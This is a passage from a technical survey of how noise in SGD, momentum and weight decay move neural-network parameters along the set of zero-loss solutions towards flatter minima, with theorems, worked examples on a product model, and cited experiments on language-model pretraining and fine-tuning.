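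In the second experiment, two-layer ReLU networks learned a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, five random starts led to five visibly different curves, all with zero training error. With label noise, ten random starts produced curves that joined the points with nearly straight pieces. In one run with noise, the training loss first dropped close to zero, and then the curve slowly shortened to about 4.3. In a run without noise, the length stayed at about 5.2.

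The fixed-point theorem does not cover these networks, because a ReLU's derivative is undefined at its kink. Blanc and colleagues therefore proved a separate result, treating the derivative there as zero. If a fitted curve switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the data require, some small change to the parameters preserves the fit and lowers the regulariser.

The effect disappeared when only one layer of weights was trained, which the derivation explains. With one trainable layer, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the trained weights, so its gradients stay constant until a unit switches on or off for one of the examples. The sharpness is therefore constant along most of the zero-loss set, leaving no flatter direction for the parameters to drift in.

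Another theorem covers two-layer networks with tanh or logistic units and a single training example. At a local minimum of the regulariser on the zero-loss set, the hidden units that contribute to the output fall into at most two groups, however many units the network has. Units in the same group have identical outgoing weights and identical activations on that example.

Blanc and colleagues also point out that adding +δ or −δ to each target at random is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that contains every example twice, once with target y + δ and once with y − δ. No network can output both values for the same input, so the gradients of the individual examples are never all zero. They suggest that data that are hard to fit for other reasons might cause a similar drift without added noise, but they do not prove this.

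### Why the analysis was only local

All the estimates in the proof are expansions around a single point θ*. They rely on the curvature, the output gradients and the division into tangent and normal directions staying close to their values at θ*. These quantities change as the parameters move along a curved set, so the errors in the expansions grow. On the hyperbola, for example, the normal direction turns from almost parallel to the v axis at (4, 0.25) to halfway between the axes at (1, 1).

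The theorem therefore covers only the first η^−1.6 steps, in which the parameters move a distance of order η^0.4. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and all constants set to 1, this is 2.5 million steps and a distance of 0.025. A smaller learning rate makes the guaranteed distance shorter. Damian and colleagues add that the proof requires this distance to be small relative to the number of parameters and the spread of curvatures, which makes it too short to affect the network's predictions.

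The theorem gives the direction in which the parameters leave a solution, but not where they go next. The matrix experiment needed a time proportional to η^−2, which is far longer than η^−1.6 when the learning rate is small. Following the drift that far requires either repeatedly updating the reference point as the parameters move, as Damian and colleagues did, or separating the slow movement along the set from the fast fluctuations around it, as Li and colleagues did.

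## What does the general theory predict, and under which assumptions?

Li and colleagues derived an equation for the slow drift that holds over the full 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, and for almost any noise that averages to zero. Damian and colleagues studied mainly label noise, but their analysis doesn't require a tiny learning rate. Both results predict that label noise moves the parameters towards flatter solutions. Neither guarantees that the parameters reach the flattest one, and neither covers ordinary training with cross-entropy.

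### Separating the slow movement from the fast

Li and colleagues measure time in units of 1/η² steps. In the usual continuous approximation, the parameters X then follow

dX = −(1/η) ∇L(X) dt + Σ(X)^½ dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which gives the strength of the noise in each direction and the correlations between directions. As η shrinks, the noise stays equally strong, but the pull towards the zero-loss set grows without limit and holds the parameters ever closer to the set. We then only need to find how they move along it.

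To isolate that movement, the analysis tracks Φ(X), the point where gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) would come to rest if it started at X. All points on a flow path have the same end point, so the gradient term moves X without changing Φ(X). The term with 1/η therefore drops out, and only the noise can change Φ(X).

For the hyperbola uv = 1, gradient flow leaves the imbalance u² − v² unchanged, so it ends at the point on the curve with the same imbalance as its start. The solution (4, 0.25), for example, has imbalance 15.9375. For η = 0.05 and a label error of ±0.2, one kick moves the parameters to (4.0025, 0.29) or (3.9975, 0.21). The imbalance is 15.9359 at both points, so gradient flow from either one leads to the same, slightly flatter solution. A kick off the curve thus has no first-order effect on Φ, but has a second-order effect that doesn't depend on its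 sign.

The theorem that turns this idea into a limit comes from probability theory. Katzenberger (1991), in *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential-Equation Forced onto a Manifold*, studied random processes pulled strongly towards a stable manifold of fixed points. In the limit of an infinitely strong pull, a process that starts elsewhere jumps to the manifold at once and stays on it. Katzenberger gave an equation for its movement there. Parsons and Rogers (2015), in *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold*, applied the same kind of reduction to biological models with many interacting individuals.

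Katzenberger's equation contains the first and second derivatives of Φ but doesn't express them in terms of the loss, which Li and colleagues did. They also replaced a condition on when the process leaves a bounded region, which is hard to check for SGD, with one that concerns only the limiting process.

### The limiting equation

Let H be the Hessian at a point Y of the set, and P the projection onto the tangent directions. H† inverts H on the normal directions and is zero on the tangent ones. The noise covariance splits into a tangent part Σ∥, a normal part Σ⊥ and a mixed part Σ⊥∥, which holds the correlations between the two. For a matrix A, write ∇³L[A] for the gradient of the weighted sum Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼHᵢⱼ, with the weights A held fixed. The equation is

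dY = Σ∥^½ dW − ½ H† ∇³L[Σ∥] dt − P ∇³L[H†Σ⊥∥] dt − ½ P ∇³L[S] dt,

where S solves HS + SH = Σ⊥. The four terms have these roles:

- The tangent noise makes the parameters wander along the set. Nothing pulls them back, so this part of the noise survives in full.
- The compensation term keeps them on the set. A straight step along a tangent leaves a curved surface, and this term cancels the error. It depends only on the shape of the set, so two losses with the same solutions have the same compensation.
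- The mixed term is a drift along the set that arises when kicks off the set correlate with kicks along it.
- The normal term is the drift derived in the previous section. The matrix S is the covariance of the fluctuations around the set, divided by η, so directions with larger fluctuations count for more.

Suppose that Y exists for all time and never leaves the region from which gradient flow leads to the set. Then, for any fixed T, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to Y(T) as η goes to zero. Li and colleagues therefore describe training as having two phases. SGD first follows gradient flow to the set for about 1/η steps, then moves along the set for about 1/η² steps. Every term in the equation contains part of Σ, so noise that vanishes on the set causes no movement on this second timescale.

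### Label noise and isotropic noise

With squared error and label noise of standard deviation s, the noise covariance on the set is s²H. This noise is purely normal, so the first three terms vanish. The solution of HS + SH = s²H is s²/2 in every normal direction, which leaves

dY = −(s²/4) P ∇tr(H) dt.

The equation contains no randomness, so in the limit, two runs that reach the set at the same point follow the same path. This path runs along the set toward lower sharpness. On the hyperbola, the imbalance decays as e^(−s²t).

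Isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction. Some training methods, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, add it on purpose. This noise produces Brownian motion along the set, together with a drift that lowers the log pseudo-determinant of the Hessian, which is the sum of the logarithms of its nonzero eigenvalues. This quantity can rank solutions differently from the trace. A solution with curvatures 4 and 4 has a lower trace than one with curvatures 1 and 10 (8 against 11), but a higher product (16 against 10). Label noise therefore favours the first solution, while the drift from isotropic noise favours the second. The Brownian motion can outweigh this drift, as it did in the experiment by Ziyin and colleagues with equal noise on both parameters.

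For other kinds of noise, the drift need not lower any fixed quantity, because S can vary from point to point. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which the noise drives the parameters around a circular set of solutions at constant speed forever.

### Larger learning rates

For η = 0.05 and s = 0.2, the limiting equation predicts that the imbalance, starting from (4, 0.25), first halves after about 6,900 steps, compared with the 4,900 found in the previous section. The prediction is higher because the equation omits the growth of the variance ηs²/(2 − ηh) with the curvature h, an effect that disappears as η goes to zero.

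Damian and colleagues keep this effect. They show that SGD with label noise approximately follows gradient descent on a regularised loss, L + λR, with

λ = ηs²/B and R = −(1/(2η)) tr log(1 − (η/2)H).

The trace of the matrix logarithm applies the logarithm to each eigenvalue and adds up the results. For one normal direction and a batch size B of 1, the slope of λR along the set is ½h′ times the variance above, which is exactly the average push from the previous section. Expanding the logarithm gives the contribution of an eigenvalue h:

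R(h) = h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …

The first term alone is a quarter of the trace, as in the limiting equation. The later terms grow faster with h, so at a large learning rate the regulariser penalises large eigenvalues disproportionately. For η = 0.1, where gradient descent becomes unstable at a curvature of 20, the values are:

| Curvature h | h/4 | R(h) | Slope of R relative to ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
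| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 3.47 | 2 |
| 19 | 4.75 | 14.98 | 20 |

Ten directions of curvature 1 have the same trace as one direction of curvature 10, but the regulariser R is 2.56 for the ten and 3.47 for the one. The difference comes from overshooting. When the factor 1 − ηh is close to −1, a displacement from the set changes sign at each step and shrinks slowly, so the effects of successive kicks accumulate. As the learning rate η rises towards 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, R therefore shifts from measuring the trace to being dominated by that eigenvalue.

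In the formula for λ, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged, which is consistent with the common practice of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

### What the theorem guarantees

Damian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the parameters at some training step are within distance γ of a point where the gradient of L/λ + R has norm at most ε. They call such parameters an (ε, γ)-stationary point.

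The definition of approximate stationarity divides the gradient by λ because λR is tiny. Without the division, every perfect fit would count as approximately stationary, and the theorem would imply nothing about the regulariser. The definition allows the distance γ because label noise keeps the parameters fluctuating by about √λ.

The proof applies the same local argument to successive stretches of training. Near a reference point, the parameters equal the path of gradient descent on the regularised loss, plus an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck fluctuation that averages to zero, plus an error. The error is at most an eighth of the movement the argument allows. After each stretch, the end of the regularised path becomes the next reference point. Unless the parameters are already near a stationary point, each stretch lowers the regularised loss by at least a fixed amount. The total decrease can only be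 of order λ, which limits the number of stretches.

In the most favourable case, the bound on the number of steps grows like ε⁻⁶ + γ⁻³, so halving ε can multiply the bound by 64. This expression omits factors that grow polynomially with the number of parameters and examples. For a network with millions of parameters, the bound shows that the number of steps is finite but gives no usable estimate of it.

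A stationary point need not be the flattest solution, because it can be a local minimum of the regulariser or a saddle point. The theorem only ensures that training comes near a stationary point, not that it stays there. The equation of Li and colleagues does not guarantee the flattest solution either, since a path that decreases the sharpness can end in a local minimum. Showing that the path reaches the global minimum takes a separate argument for each model, such as the one they give for a sparse-regression model.

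### The assumptions one by one

Li and colleagues assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives and that its minimisers form a smooth manifold. The loss on this manifold need not be zero. Cooper's theorem makes the manifold assumption plausible for networks with smooth activations. ReLU networks violate the differentiability assumption wherever a unit switches on or off.

**Constant Hessian rank.** The Hessian must have one positive eigenvalue for each normal direction everywhere on the set. Squared error satisfies this where Cooper's independence condition holds. If the loss rises like the fourth power of the distance in some direction, the curvature there is zero and the pull back toward the set is much weaker. According to *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026), fluctuations around a minimum of order m scale as η^(1/m). With η = 0.0001 and constants set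 to 1, they are 0.01 for a quadratic minimum and 0.1 for a fourth-power one. The formula for S doesn't apply in the fourth-power case because it assumes the loss rises quadratically away from the set.

Damian and colleagues assume that, near perfect fits, the loss is at most a constant times the gradient's length raised to some power above 1. They don't need a manifold or a constant rank. Their assumption rules out regions where the gradient is far too small for the remaining loss, but it allows the smallest positive curvature to shrink to zero during training.

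Li and colleagues assume a **small learning rate**. They prove a limit as η goes to zero, but don't bound the error at any particular η. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) argues that the standard continuous approximation doesn't faithfully reproduce SGD at finite learning rates. This objection applies to the informal derivation but not to the theorem, because Li and colleagues wrote the discrete steps of SGD directly in Katzenberger's form. How well the limit describes a real training run is an empirical question. Damian and colleagues allow any learning rate safely below 2 divided by an upper bound on the curvature, if λ is small, which a large batch can ensure.

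Li and colleagues require only that training start at a point from which gradient flow leads to the set. For the hyperbola, this includes the whole plane except the line u = −v, from which the flow leads to the saddle point at the origin. Starting points on one side of this line lead to the positive branch, and those on the other side lead to the negative branch. Damian and colleagues require a start very close to an almost perfect fit. Both theories therefore take the result of early training as given.

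The theory assumes that training runs for **enough steps**. With η = 0.001 and s = 0.2, the imbalance on the hyperbola takes 25 million steps to shrink by a factor of e. A run that stops soon after fitting the data shows almost no drift, even if every other assumption holds.

### Where solutions cross

The first two assumptions both fail at singular points, where the zero-loss set isn't a smooth surface. For example, changing the product model's target from 1 to 0 creates a singular point at the origin. The loss becomes ½u²v², and the solutions are the two axes, which cross there. The Hessian has one positive eigenvalue, u², on the u axis away from the origin but none at the origin, so its rank drops from 1 to 0.

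By Cooper's theorem, such targets are exceptional, and any nonzero target turns the cross back into a hyperbola. But the crossing, at the origin, is the flattest solution, so label noise pushes the parameters towards it. On the u axis, u² decays as e^(−s²t) under the limiting equation, so the path approaches the origin without reaching it. The equation therefore holds over any fixed stretch of slow time, but not at the origin itself. The theorem of Damian and colleagues still applies on a bounded region around the crossing, because their condition on the gradient holds there.

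The same problem occurs in the sparse-regression model of Li and colleagues. All the stationary points of the drift lie on the boundary of the manifold, where some parameters are zero and the limiting equation is undefined. Li and colleagues needed a special argument to show that the path converges to the right stationary point.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes a replacement for the limiting equation at singular points when the noise is isotropic. Larsson classifies solutions by how fast the volume of nearby points with loss below ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. This volume shrinks like √ε near a typical point on the axes, and more slowly, like √ε log(1/ε), near the origin, where they cross. The origin therefore counts as more singular. The proposed process moves within one class of solutions until it hits a more singular one, and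 the pull toward the more singular class grows without limit as the process approaches it. For the two axes, the process reaches the origin and stops there.

Larsson hasn't proved that the actual dynamics converge to this process. The argument doesn't cover label noise, and it requires a loss that equals its Taylor series near every point, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Cross-entropy

If the loss approaches its infimum only as the parameters go to infinity, as can happen with the logistic loss, gradient flow doesn't converge, so Φ is undefined and there is no set of minimizers to start near. Neither theorem applies in this case, even with a smaller learning rate or a longer run.

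Damian and colleagues restore a finite minimum by flipping each label with probability p at each step. A confident output then has a large loss whenever the label flips, and the expected loss is lowest when the output for the correct class equals log((1 − p)/p). This value is 1.39 for p = 0.2 and 4.60 for p = 0.01, and it goes to infinity as p goes to zero. The theorem then holds for the expected loss with flipped labels, the setting of their image-classification experiments.

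### Momentum

Most practitioners don't use plain SGD. With heavy-ball momentum, each update also includes β times the previous one. Damian and colleagues show that this multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), which is a factor of ten for the common choice β = 0.9. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) builds on the slow equation of Li and colleagues to study Adam.

More momentum speeds up the drift only to a point. Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, Faster*, compare two times. With momentum close to 1, the fluctuations around the set take about 1/(1 − β) steps to settle. Moving a fixed distance along the set takes a number of steps proportional to (1 − β)²/η². Raising β shortens the second time but lengthens the first, and the slower of the two processes limits training. For a fixed noise strength, the times are equal when (1 − β)³ is proportional to η², which gives

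1 − β = C η^(2/3).

Under this rule the drift takes about η^(−2/3) steps instead of η⁻². Ignoring constants, that is a hundred steps instead of a million for η = 0.001. In the limiting equation, label noise still moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian, so momentum changes the speed of the drift but not its direction.

Cowsik and colleagues let the noise strength go to zero before the learning rate, and in that limit the drift is always far slower than the settling. The drift and settling times can be equal only at a nonzero noise strength. The rule therefore extrapolates beyond the limit that justifies the equation, which is a weak point in the derivation.

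Experiments support the extrapolation. Cowsik and colleagues measured the convergence time of a two-layer linear network with five training examples, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. Convergence was fastest with an exponent of 2/3, and C was about 0.2, compared with a predicted 0.17. The best exponent was the same with tanh and ReLU units.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to perfect training accuracy without label noise, and continued training with label noise for a fixed number of epochs at various values of β. The β with the best test accuracy followed the rule with a fitted exponent of 0.660, close to 2/3. However, test accuracy measures the speed of the drift only if flatter solutions generalise better in this network, which Cowsik and colleagues assume.

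## Does ordinary minibatch noise cause any drift?

When a network can fit every example exactly, minibatch noise vanishes as SGD approaches the zero-loss set, and with a small learning rate the parameters stop there. When no network can fit every example, as in next-word prediction, the noise persists, and a theorem predicts a drift towards flatter solutions. Experiments on synthetic text agree with this, but real language models tend to become more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues.

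### Noise that dies out at a perfect fit

The product model needs a second example before its minibatches can differ. Let the model map x to uvx, and let the examples be x = 1 with target 1 and x = ½ with target ½. The perfect fits still form the hyperbola uv = 1. Write e for uv − 1. By the same algebra as for label noise, a step on one example multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by

1 − η²x⁴e².

Label noise keeps the error at a typical size forever, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. Here the error e shrinks at every step, and the reductions in the imbalance add up to a finite total. Starting from (4, 0.5) with η = 0.05, SGD lowers the imbalance by about 0.2% on average before it stops. Gradient descent on both examples at once lowers it by 0.13%, so even this small change is mostly not due to noise. In the earlier example, label noise (s = 0.2) lowers the imbalance by 0.2% in at most 20 steps.

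Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I*, proves a general version. With squared error and bounded output gradients, the variance of the minibatch noise is at most a constant times the loss. If the squared length of the loss gradient is also at least a constant times the loss, then for a small enough fixed learning rate, the expected loss falls by a constant factor per step, and the parameters converge to a single perfect fit with probability 1.

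The parameters stop because the size of a step is roughly proportional to the square root of the loss. If the loss falls by 1% per step, the steps shrink by about 0.5%, and all future steps together cover at most about 200 times the length of the current one. With noise of constant strength, the loss instead levels off at a value proportional to the learning rate, and the parameters settle only if the trainer lowers the learning rate towards zero.

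The condition on the gradient rules out saddle points and poor local minima, so it cannot hold across the whole loss landscape of a real network. But it holds near a zero-loss set if the normal curvatures stay well above zero and the Hessian varies smoothly there. Wojtowytsch also proves convergence from any starting point under other conditions. That proof relies on the noise eventually moving the parameters close to the set, which may take far longer than any real training run.

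### Fast drift, slow drift and none

Shalova and colleagues cover many kinds of noise with one theory. They write the noisy loss as L̂(θ, ξ), where the random variables ξᵢ have mean zero and variance σ², and setting them all to zero gives back the ordinary loss L. For small noise, the average step is

−η ∇L − ησ² ∇R, with R = ½ Σᵢ ∂²L̂/∂ξᵢ² at ξ = 0.

On the zero-loss set, the first term vanishes. If R has a slope along the set, the parameters move along the set in the direction that lowers R, covering a fixed distance in about 1/(ησ²) steps. By the theorem, this description becomes exact as η and σ both go to zero.

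Dropout is the main example. At each step it switches off each hidden unit with probability p and multiplies the outputs of the others by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average output of each unit the same. The variance σ² is then p/(1 − p). In a network with one hidden layer, let cⱼ be the contribution of unit j to the output f. Averaged over the dropout noise, the squared error on an example is

(f − y)² + σ² Σⱼ cⱼ².

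Dropout adds a penalty to the average loss, and this penalty usually has a slope along the zero-loss set. At a perfect fit, the units' contributions to the output on each example must add up to its target, so the penalty is lowest when all units contribute equally.

For label noise, the same average is (f − y)² + σ², and the extra term is constant, so R has no slope. Minibatch noise changes only the weights of the examples in the loss, and these changes average out, so R is zero. Shalova and colleagues call such noise degenerate. Degenerate noise can move the parameters only through fluctuations around the set, which takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.001, the faster time scale is 9,000 steps for dropout with probability 0.1, while label noise of the same variance takes 9 million steps.

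Faster drift does not always lead to flatter solutions. On the hyperbola uv = 1, the single hidden unit always contributes 1, so the dropout penalty is constant and there is no fast drift. Adding random noise to the parameters before computing each gradient gives R = ½ tr(H), which lowers the sharpness on the fast time scale. In a linear model with weights uⱼ² − vⱼ², dropout penalises the squares of these weights, which favours spreading the weight over many inputs. Label noise penalises uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given weight, the smallest value of this penalty is the weight's absolute value, so label noise tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

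Shalova and colleagues prove that minibatch noise does not move the parameters along the set of zero-loss solutions on either time scale. They analyse a version of SGD that includes each of the N examples in a batch independently with probability m/N, so the batch size varies around m. The slow drift vanishes because the noise is zero on the set, as in the equation of Li and colleagues. Standard SGD, which shuffles the data and splits them into fixed-size batches, also has no noise on the set.

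Minibatches can still speed up a drift that label noise causes, without changing its direction. In the proof by Shalova and colleagues, the drift speeds up by a factor of 1 plus the variance of the random example weights, although their formal statement has the square root of this factor. For batches of m examples out of N, the factor in the proof equals N/m, which agrees with the 1/B in the formula of Damian and colleagues. Combining minibatches with dropout does not change R.

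### Larger learning rates

In *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, Wojtowytsch (2021) studies a continuous-time model that also allows larger learning rates. The noise is equally strong in all directions, and its variance is proportional to the loss, so it vanishes on the zero-loss set. Below a threshold learning rate, any stable long-run distribution of the parameters lies entirely on this set. Above the threshold, the noise can keep the parameters spread out around it.

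Just above the threshold, the parameters spend most of their time near flat solutions. With two normal directions, the density near a solution is inversely proportional to the arithmetic-geometric mean of the two curvatures. To compute this mean, one repeatedly replaces the two numbers with their ordinary average and the square root of their product until they agree. Curvatures of 10 and 10 give 10, and curvatures of 1 and 100 give about 26, so the first solution is about 2.6 times as likely. Under weak noise of constant strength, the two solutions would be equally likely, because the density would depend only on the product of the curvatures, which is 100 for both.

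This is only suggestive for real networks. Real minibatch noise acts in at most as many directions as there are examples, and near a perfect fit almost all of these are normal to the set. The model also requires a zero-loss set of finite extent, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Nobody had proved that the parameters approach the long-run distribution.

### When the noise persists

The argument for stopping assumes that every example reaches its own minimum loss, which is often untrue. Cross-entropy on a finite data set never reaches zero, so its gradients never vanish completely during training. But Wojtowytsch bounds the noise variance by a constant times the loss in this case too, so the noise fades if the loss approaches zero. The noise persists when a network is too small to fit its data, or when its training images change at random, as in the experiments of Di Carlo and colleagues.

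The noise also persists when the input does not determine the target. This happens in Blanc and colleagues' artificial data set, which contains every example twice with different targets, and in ordinary text, where several words can follow the same opening. The best a model can do is give each word its true probability. Its average loss then equals the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the words are.

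The product model illustrates this too. Suppose that after some opening the next word is "rain" with probability 0.7 and "sun" with probability 0.3, and that the model gives "rain" probability 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). The loss is lowest when uv = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so the minimisers again form a hyperbola. At any minimiser, the derivative of the loss with respect to uv is −0.3 when the word is "rain" and 0.7 when it is "sun". This derivative averages zero, but its square averages 0.21, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about 0.21η² per step. For η = 0.05, it halves in about 1,300 steps of plain SGD, without any added label noise.

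Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that this holds for language models in general. Their theorem concerns masked language modelling, in which the model fills in a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Each training step uses a fresh sentence. They assume that the model can match the true probabilities exactly, which they call the saturation regime, and otherwise make the same assumptions about the loss and its minimisers as Li and colleagues.

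The key step is the Bartlett identity, which says that the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian wherever the predicted probabilities are correct. In the example, the average squared derivative is 0.21, and so is the second derivative of the loss with respect to uv, 0.7 × 0.3. Minibatch noise then has the same structure as label noise with s = 1, and the limiting equation of Li and colleagues becomes

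dY = −(1/(4B)) P ∇tr(H) dt,

for batch size B, with time again in units of 1/η² steps. The loss here is the average over all possible text, not over a finite training set. The drift therefore does nothing to close a gap between training loss and test loss. Any benefit must come from differences between models that already predict equally well.

### Equal loss, different performance

Liu and colleagues looked for such differences on three synthetic corpora. The first came from a random grammar, the second from a hidden Markov model, which emits words according to a sequence of unobserved states, and the third from OPT, an existing language model, using only its 2,000 most frequent tokens (words or pieces of words). They could compute the true probabilities for each corpus, so they knew that the lowest achievable losses were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 respectively. They trained transformers with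 2 million to 730 million parameters on the first and third corpora, and LSTMs, an older type of network, on the second.

They usually tested a trained model by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its internal representations to recover a hidden feature of the sentence, such as a node in its grammar tree. In one comparison, they kept training after the loss had converged. The trace of the Hessian continued to fall, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar corpus and 4.0 points on the Markov corpus.

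In another comparison, they trained a transformer with 235 million parameters twice on the grammar corpus, once normally and once with an additional objective designed to harm later performance. They also tested the true word probabilities themselves as a representation, which amounts to a model that is a perfect lookup table:

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
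| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss and the worst accuracy, so the predicted probabilities do not determine how useful the representation is. On a third task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the harmed model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Larger models also did better at nearly equal loss. On the grammar corpus, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as model size increased, while the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6.

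Only the comparison with continued training bears directly on drift, since the others change the objective or the size of the network. Even there, the theorem may not explain the result. It describes plain SGD, but Liu and colleagues trained with AdamW, whose weight decay can itself move parameters between solutions of equal loss. They also used batches of 4,096 and trained for somewhat more than 30,000 steps, whereas the theorem's time scale, B/η², would be about 4 billion steps for plain SGD with that batch size and a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW rescales its steps, so this figure doesn't carry over directly, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a visible effect so early.

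They also prove that choosing the flattest solution can produce a useful representation. In a one-layer transformer that fills in a missing bracket in a balanced string, the flattest solution counts left and right brackets, while sharper solutions can use random features to memorise the answers. After fitting n examples of a related counting task, the flattest solution makes no errors on that task with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The theorem doesn't cover SGD. Because the rest of a balanced string determines the missing bracket and the theorem uses squared error, the loss can reach zero, where minibatch noise would cause no drift.

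When Liu and colleagues wrote, reaching the saturation regime on real text required too much compute. While the loss is still falling, the ordinary gradient also moves the parameters, and its effect can outweigh a drift that is smaller by a factor of η.

### No benefit from noise in a single pass

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found no lasting benefit from minibatch noise when a network sees each example only once, as large language models mostly do. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the web-text corpus C4, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, they approximated a single pass with ten passes over randomly altered images. They repeated the experiments with many passes over small subsets, such as 50,000 images or about 100 million tokens.

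On the small subsets, training with small batches progressed more slowly at first but often reached a lower final test loss. In the single-pass runs, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps, and small batches helped only by reducing the compute per step.

A model trained with more noise could still have learned a different function, so Vyas and colleagues changed the batch size during training. For GPT-2-small they raised it from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the run. The loss quickly dropped and then followed a shifted copy of the curve from a run that used 512 throughout. They also compared the models' output probabilities on the same test inputs. After the switch, the model differed from a low-noise model at the same loss about as much as two low-noise models with different random starts differed from each other. For the image network, they repeated the comparison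 with identical starting weights and got the same result.

The golden path hypothesis is that SGD follows the same route as noiseless gradient descent, with some jitter around it. The paper that introduced it also proves a version for quadratic losses with constant noise. The curvature of a quadratic loss is the same everywhere, so there is no flatter region to drift towards, and the theorem is not evidence for or against drift.

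The experiments are good evidence that minibatch noise doesn't lead to different predictions in single-pass training runs of ordinary length. They don't contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models had nearly the same loss but different internal representations. Vyas and colleagues did not measure sharpness or performance on other tasks, and they note that the golden path need not exist in parameter space. Their GPT-2-small run also lasted only about 4,800 steps.

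### Flatness in real pretraining

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness directly in language models trained on real text. The models had 93 million and 170 million parameters and were trained with AdamW. Early in training, the largest Hessian eigenvalues fell steeply and the loss surface widened along a random direction. Later, the surface was wider with batches of 0.49 million tokens than with batches of 7.8 million. This fits the idea of noise driving training towards flatter regions, but the larger batches also reached a lower loss, so the comparison is between solutions of different quality rather than points on one set of minimisers.

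Longer pretraining seems to have the opposite effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

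To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of fixed size to the finished weights. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise harmed its predictions. For small noise, the average rise in loss is proportional to a weighted trace of the Hessian, so by this measure the models became sharper with training. Any flattening by minibatch noise was therefore too weak to prevent this sharpening, but the result doesn't refute the theorem, because the loss was still falling.

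In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. They reduced this curvature with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. When fine-tuned on computer code to the same loss, a 60-million-parameter model trained with SAM on 192 billion tokens lost 80% less of its original ability than one trained with AdamW. The advantage remained when they compared base models with equal pretraining loss. In a 1-billion-parameter model, a short SAM phase at the end of training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on a music data set.

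Learning-rate decay might contribute to the rising sharpness, since smaller steps can settle at sharper points. Consistent with this, Watts and colleagues found less forgetting after pretraining with higher peak learning rates or shorter decay phases. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports a direct test on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Two runs continued from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, one at a constant learning rate and one with decay over the second half. Sharpness fell slightly in both, with no clear difference between them. But the runs were short and used different data from the original training, so they are weak evidence against an effect of decay.

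Flatter solutions don't do better on every task. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares pairs of fine-tuned models with nearly equal loss on the new task. The flatter model scored higher on that task in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the setting. But when the length of fine-tuning varied, a higher trace correlated with lower general ability (−0.19 at fixed loss) and a higher score on the new task (+0.34).

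## How do weight decay and Adam move parameters along the zero-loss set?

Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, moves a network along the zero-loss set even when training involves no randomness. It leads towards solutions with small parameters, which need not be flat. Unlike weight decay, the optimiser Adam needs noise to cause drift. It uses a separate step size for each parameter, so it lowers a different measure of sharpness from SGD. Two networks that reach the zero-loss set at the same point can therefore end at different solutions if their optimisers differ.

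### Drift without noise

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Here ‖θ‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and λ is now the strength of the decay. A step becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηλθₖ.

At a perfect fit, ∇L is zero, so only the weight decay term remains, and it pulls the parameters towards the origin. The component of this pull normal to the zero-loss set moves them off the set until the loss gradient balances it, at a distance proportional to λ. Nothing balances the tangential component, so the parameters move along the set by an amount of order ηλ per step.

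Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, turn this into a theorem about gradient flow as λ goes to zero. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path approaches the one without weight decay, which ends at Φ(θ₀), the end point of gradient flow from the starting position. At times of order 1/λ, a slow phase becomes visible. With time in units of 1/λ, the parameters follow

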